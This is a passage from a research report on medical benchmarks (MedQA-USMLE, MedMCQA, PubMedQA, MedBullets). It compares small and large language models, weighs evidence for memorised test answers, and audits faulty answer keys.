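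Google had also trained both MedGemma models on practice questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The *MedGemma Technical Report* lists 1,000 PubMedQA training questions, but the whole expert-labelled set has only 1,000 questions, including the 500 used for the test. The report also states that Google used only the training portions, so the figure may be a mistake or refer to other questions. If the training data did include the test questions, MedGemma 4B benefited little, because it scored only 73.4% on the test.

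DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4 Flash, but both scored 86.8% across the four benchmarks. On the three exam benchmarks, Pro alone solved about 90 questions and Flash alone solved about 81. The interval for Pro's lead runs from about −0.6 to 1.3 points, so the models are equivalent within a margin of 2 points. Without the answer choices, both scored about 60% and were still only 1.1 points apart, so a ceiling effect did not cause the tie. Similar ability is the simplest explanation. Shared recall could have closed a typical 10-point gap this far only if both models had remembered about 97% of the answers, but they scored 89%.

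### Questions that every model missed

All twelve paired models missed the same 107 questions: 48 in MedMCQA, 42 in PubMedQA, 12 in MedQA-USMLE and 5 in MedBullets. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer instead of the official one. Some of the MedMCQA questions had garbled choices, and many of the PubMedQA ones depended on whether a qualified finding counted as "yes" or "maybe".

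The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 check the answer keys, with a second review to look for arguments in favour of each key. It still rejected the keys to 65 of the 107 questions, judging 18 wrong and most of the others ambiguous or no better than an alternative. It also rejected 60 keys among 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing these 125 questions raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and changed the ranking only by moving V4 Flash slightly ahead of V4 Pro. Faulty keys therefore did not create the size gaps or hide much larger ones. No doctor has confirmed these judgements, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

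The researchers selected these 107 questions because every model had missed them, so no model could have repeated a faulty key among them. The lack of repeated faulty keys is therefore not evidence against memorisation. If all twelve models had memorised a wrong key, the question would be among the 1,448 that they all appeared to solve. The audit covered 60 of those and found no faults, but a sample that small could easily miss a fault rate of up to about 5%, or some 70 questions.

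### What the results support for each benchmark

On MedQA-USMLE, the larger models have a clear lead, part of which is hidden because they score close to the maximum. Nothing in the study suggests that memorisation has narrowed the gap. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the MedGemma scores conflict.

The accuracy gap between small and large models is wider on MedBullets than on MedQA-USMLE mainly because MedBullets is harder. On the ability scale, the difference between the two sizes' average scores is about 0.8 on MedBullets and 0.9 on MedQA-USMLE. The small models' larger drop from MedQA-USMLE to MedBullets is therefore not evidence that they had memorised MedQA-USMLE. MedBullets is also not an unseen test, because it has been public since 2022.

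The larger models also score clearly higher on MedMCQA, but doctors should check its answer key before anyone draws conclusions from small differences between models.

On PubMedQA, small and large models score about the same on average, and the scores are too low for both to have memorised most of the answers. The study cannot rule out that the models memorised a smaller share, because its other two settings don't work on yes-or-no questions. Researchers could test for this by using Jin and colleagues' method to write new questions from articles published after the models were trained.
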